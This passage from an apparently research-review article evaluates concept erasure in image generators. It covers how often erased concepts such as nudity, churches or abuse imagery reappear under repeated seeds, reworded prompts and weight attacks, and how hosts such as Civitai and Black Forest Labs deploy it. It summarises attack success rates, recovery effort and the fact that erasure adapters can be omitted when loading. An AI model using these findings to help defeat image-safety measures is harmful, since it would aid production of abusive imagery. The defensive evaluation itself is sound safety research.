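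6. Test many concepts of each kind, because thousands of pictures of one church say little about objects in general. For concept inversion on ESD, the ten objects' relative scores have a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. If styles vary as much, comparing ten objects with ten styles would have a margin of error of about 23 points. Forty of each would reduce it to about 11.

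## Whether breakable erasure still protects against casual misuse

A developer who has erased churches from an image generator may accept that an expert can recover the concept, but still want to know whether erasure stops everyone else from generating churches. That depends on what the user does. Some people type the concept's name and accept whatever the model produces. Others reword the request and keep trying. A few have the model's weights and the skill to attack them.

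### Typing the concept's name

Even critics of erasure agree that it helps against casual misuse. Pham and colleagues used learned words to get past all seven methods they tested, but they found all seven effective when the prompt named the concept, even for kinds of concept that a method's developers had not tried. They conclude that erasure can protect against "obviously-offensive text inputs".

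Some of the methods were not very effective. Selective Amnesia still drew a church in 56.2% of pictures, compared with 79.6% for the original model, and a French horn still appeared in 62.4% of pictures made with a negative prompt. But ESD and Ablating Concepts drew the erased object in less than 1% of pictures for each of the ten objects.

### The same prompt with another seed

Those rates are for single pictures, but anyone can generate more from the same prompt. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of doing so in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*. They generated one picture from each of 200 nudity prompts with a fixed seed, then 20 from each with ordinary random seeds. They did not optimise the prompts or the noise, and they used the OpenNSFW2 detector to classify the pictures.

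The table's third column covers only the prompts that had produced no nudity with the fixed seed. The last two columns use the rate in that column as $p$ in $1-(1-p)^n$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ tries.

| Method | Nudity, all prompts | Nudity, prompts that had passed once | At least once in 10 tries | At least once in 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.2% | 70% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
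| Forget-Me-Not | 81.1% | 55% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| UCE | 33.5% | 25% | 94% | Over 99% |
| Receler | 17.3% | 12% | 72% | 92% |
| ESD | 12.8% | 7% | 52% | 77% |
| ACE | 12.3% | 4% | 34% | 56% |
| SalUn | 2.2% | 1% | 10% | 18% |

As with BEAP's repeated tries, these figures are upper limits, because some prompts work more often than others. On ESD, the difference between prompts is large. With the fixed seed, 172 of the 200 prompts passed, and ESD failed on 7% of their 3,440 further pictures, or about 241. It failed 510 times in all, so the other 28 prompts must account for about 269 failures in 560 pictures, or 48%. The prompts that passed probably vary too. If a tenth of them worked 70% of the time and the rest never did, ten tries would succeed on only 10% of them. The paper reports failures per picture rather than per prompt, so the true figure for ten tries on ESD could be anywhere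 from 7% to 52%.

The formula needs no such correction for a single prompt. Komaei Koma and colleagues also generated 500 pictures for each of ten erased objects, using a different seed for each picture. With ESD, 2.6% of the church pictures still showed a church, which gives a 23% chance of at least one church in ten tries and 93% in a hundred. On average, a user would need about 38 pictures to get a church with ESD, about 12 with UCE and about 250 with Receler, compared with 1.4 with the original model. Receler's rate rests on only two pictures, which the classifier could have misjudged. Erased styles can return in the same way. With ESD, Van Gogh's style remained in 1.6% of pictures and a crayon style in 15.6%.

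The paper calls this "probabilistic forgetting" and warns that fixed-seed tests create a "safety illusion". A fixed seed can make an individual prompt look safe, but it didn't hide the overall failure rate, which for ESD was 14.0% with one seed and 12.8% with twenty. The paper's headline figure, reappearance in up to 55% of generations, comes from Forget-Me-Not, which had barely reduced nudity.

The true rates may be higher than those the detector measured. Human judges looked at 2,000 pictures per method, from 100 of the prompts, and found nudity in 24.0% of those from ESD. OpenNSFW2 flagged 12.8% of the full set, and NudeNet only 5.3%. Erasure also falls short on newer models such as FLUX.1 [dev], where EraseAnything lowered the rate only from 38.9% to 25.1%.

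Komaei Koma and colleagues think the cause lies in how developers train the edit. Fine-tuning allows only a limited number of updates before it damages the model, and most random seeds waste an update because they don't bring out what remains of the concept. Their remedy draws pictures from 20 seeds at each step, scores each for the concept with a classifier, and trains on the four with the highest scores. Each picture's loss gets the weight

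$$w_i = \frac{a_i}{\bar a + \gamma}$$

where $a_i$ is its score, $\bar a$ is the average over the 20, and $\gamma$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero once the concept is nearly gone. On ESD, this cut the reappearance rate from 7% to 2%. It also lowered UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate from 76.4% to 23.3%, so closing off the unlucky seeds helped against a deliberate attack as well. Training took about three hours longer.

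### Rewording the request, and attacking the weights

A patient user can get much further by rewording the prompt. BEAP's readable paraphrases nearly always recovered nudity, though a person working by hand, without its language model and scoring models, would probably do worse. Komaei Koma and colleagues also assumed that the service allowed repeated queries, and did not model rate limits or throttling. They exclude services that allow far fewer than 100 queries or don't return the pictures.

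Erasure does little against someone who has the weights and the skill to train a new word embedding for the concept or fine-tune it back in. If the original model is public, TRACER can reveal what the developer erased, but the attacker can just download the original instead.

Skilled users also matter because they can easily share their attacks. A learned word embedding is a tiny file, and an adversarial prompt is just text. Thousands of people can use what one person finds, so the number who could build an attack understates the number who could use it. However, a text box can't accept an embedding, and attacks don't always transfer to other erased models.

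### Hosted services and downloadable models

A provider that runs the model itself can filter its pictures and act against users who keep trying. Suppose the erased model shows the concept in 7% of pictures and a separate image filter misses a quarter of those. If the two fail independently, the concept gets through in $0.07 \times 0.25 = 1.75\%$ of tries. The chance of at least one success in ten tries falls from at most 52% to at most 16%, and every blocked picture gives the provider a reason to warn or suspend the user. The failures may not be independent, since an odd or blurred picture could get past both defences.

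These safeguards don't apply on a home computer, where the user can delete the filter and nobody counts the attempts. After Receler has erased churches from a model, recovering one takes an average of 250 pictures, or about 21 minutes at five seconds per picture.

*Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) gives figures that companies reported to Thorn, a child-safety organisation. Thorn did not audit them. Civitai, a site where people share and run image models, had flagged 252,511 prompts that seemed to seek child sexual abuse material, or 0.027% of all requests. Civitai warns such users and suspends those who persist. Invoke, which sells image-generation software, had flagged 2,822 such prompts on its hosted product and said it had not expected so many attempts on a commercial service. It had no figures for its open-source version because that version sends no usage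 data back.

These counts show that people type prohibited requests into services that can identify them. Erasure is most likely to help against blunt requests like these.

### Erasure in released products

According to its code repository, Civitai uses SPM, a published erasure method, to train a separate adapter for each unwanted concept, then merges the adapters into one for its on-site generator. In a press release, Civitai said the technology "can disable an AI model's ability to generate harmful content". The research doesn't support a claim that strong. In the BEAP tests, SPM hardly reduced nudity even from ordinary prompts, although Civitai's own adapters may work better.

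Portnoff also reports that Civitai detected 178 pictures of abuse material in its generator's output. We can't tell from that number what SPM achieved, because Civitai also filters prompts and pictures. Civitai had not added these protections to all the Stable Diffusion 1.5 models that visitors could download, though it said it was working on this. It kept some models off the download list so that it could apply the filters and SPM on its own servers.

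Black Forest Labs, the company behind Flux, does something similar before releasing its models. Its *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) describes several rounds of fine-tuning that suppress certain concepts in the FLUX.2 models, to prevent sexual images of children and nonconsensual sexual images of real people. The model card that NVIDIA hosts for FLUX.1 Kontext [dev] describes similar training. Neither document gives enough detail to compare the method with ESD or UCE.

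Black Forest Labs hired a testing firm, Cinder, to attack the FLUX.2 models at several stages of training with nearly 4,000 prompts, and people judged the results. Some prompts asked directly and others used indirect wording or scrambled spelling, which is roughly what someone without technical skill might try. Fine-tuning reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. This is the best available evidence that suppressing concepts can work against casual users of a current model, but the company commissioned it. The published chart also gives each model's rate relative to the worst model tested, so the share of prompts that still worked is unclear.

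The tests did not cover attackers who fine-tune the model. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to raise the skill, data and computing power that such attackers need, but it has not measured by how much. It also points out that a developer can't recall every copy of a released model if someone finds a weakness later.

When a concept is erased matters as much as how. An erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 protects only against people who choose to use it, because anyone can download the original for free. Black Forest Labs suppressed the concepts before releasing FLUX.2, so an attacker should have no unsuppressed version to go back to.

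### How people actually make abusive pictures

The field evidence is thin, and it concerns committed offenders more than casual users. Partnership on AI (2024) reports that dark-web communities making child sexual abuse material still relied mostly on models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which other people had trained further on adult sexual content. Some offenders then fine-tuned these models themselves. Erasing concepts from a new model does not affect copies of older models already in circulation.

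No published study appears to have measured whether erasure reduces real misuse. Attack success rates don't measure this, because they leave out how many people would try an attack and how soon they would give up.

The closest work on attacker effort studies a different safeguard, removing a concept from the training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) measures how many extra queries an attacker needs after this filtering. It uses pictures of a child wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in and filters children out of the training set. When the filter missed a small percentage of the pictures of children, attackers needed only a few more queries than on an unfiltered model. Fine-tuning could bring the concept back even after perfect filtering. Researchers could count extra queries for erased models in the same way.

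A hosted service could directly measure how erasure affects users' behaviour. It could pick a harmless concept that it already blocks, such as a trademarked character, and randomly assign accounts to a generator with or without the erasure, leaving its filters unchanged. It could then compare how many users in each group ever get the character, how many pictures they generate before they do, and how many stop trying.

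### Whether to rely on it

The best argument for erasure is that, unlike a separate filter, it stays in place when someone copies the model, but this doesn't hold for every method. Civitai's repository explains how to load an SPM, an erasure adapter, as a separate module, which a user can leave out. Anyone distributing a model protected this way should merge the adapter into the weights first.

Erasure also adds effort, and some people will give up when their first few tries fail. Having to generate 38 pictures to get one church, instead of 1.4, is a real obstacle on a service that charges per picture or limits requests, but a small one for someone who can leave a computer running while they do something else.

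The main argument against relying on erasure is that it may make people careless. Pham and colleagues write that it "provides a false sense of security". A developer who believes the concept is gone may release weights it would otherwise have kept private, or spend less on other protections. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) describes several protections that companies still neglect. For instance, sites that host models don't consistently check uploads, and search engines don't consistently remove abusive tools from their results.

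There is little evidence so far that erasure has replaced other safeguards. Civitai combines it with prompt filters, image filters, human review and suspensions, and Black Forest Labs combines it with filtered training data, licence terms and takedown requests. The greater danger may be how companies describe erasure to others. A customer who reads that a technique can "disable" an ability has no reason to add a filter, but would have one if told that the model still draws a church in one of every 38 pictures.
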